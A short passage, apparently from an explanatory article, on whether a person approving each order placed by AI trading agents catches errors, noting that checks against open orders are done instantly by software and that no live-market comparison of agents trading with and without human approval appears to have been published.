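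A person approving these orders would have had to compare each one with all the model's open orders, which software does instantly. For the other kinds of error, including misread instructions and bad judgement, nobody seems to have published a live-market test of the same agents trading with and without a person approving each order.
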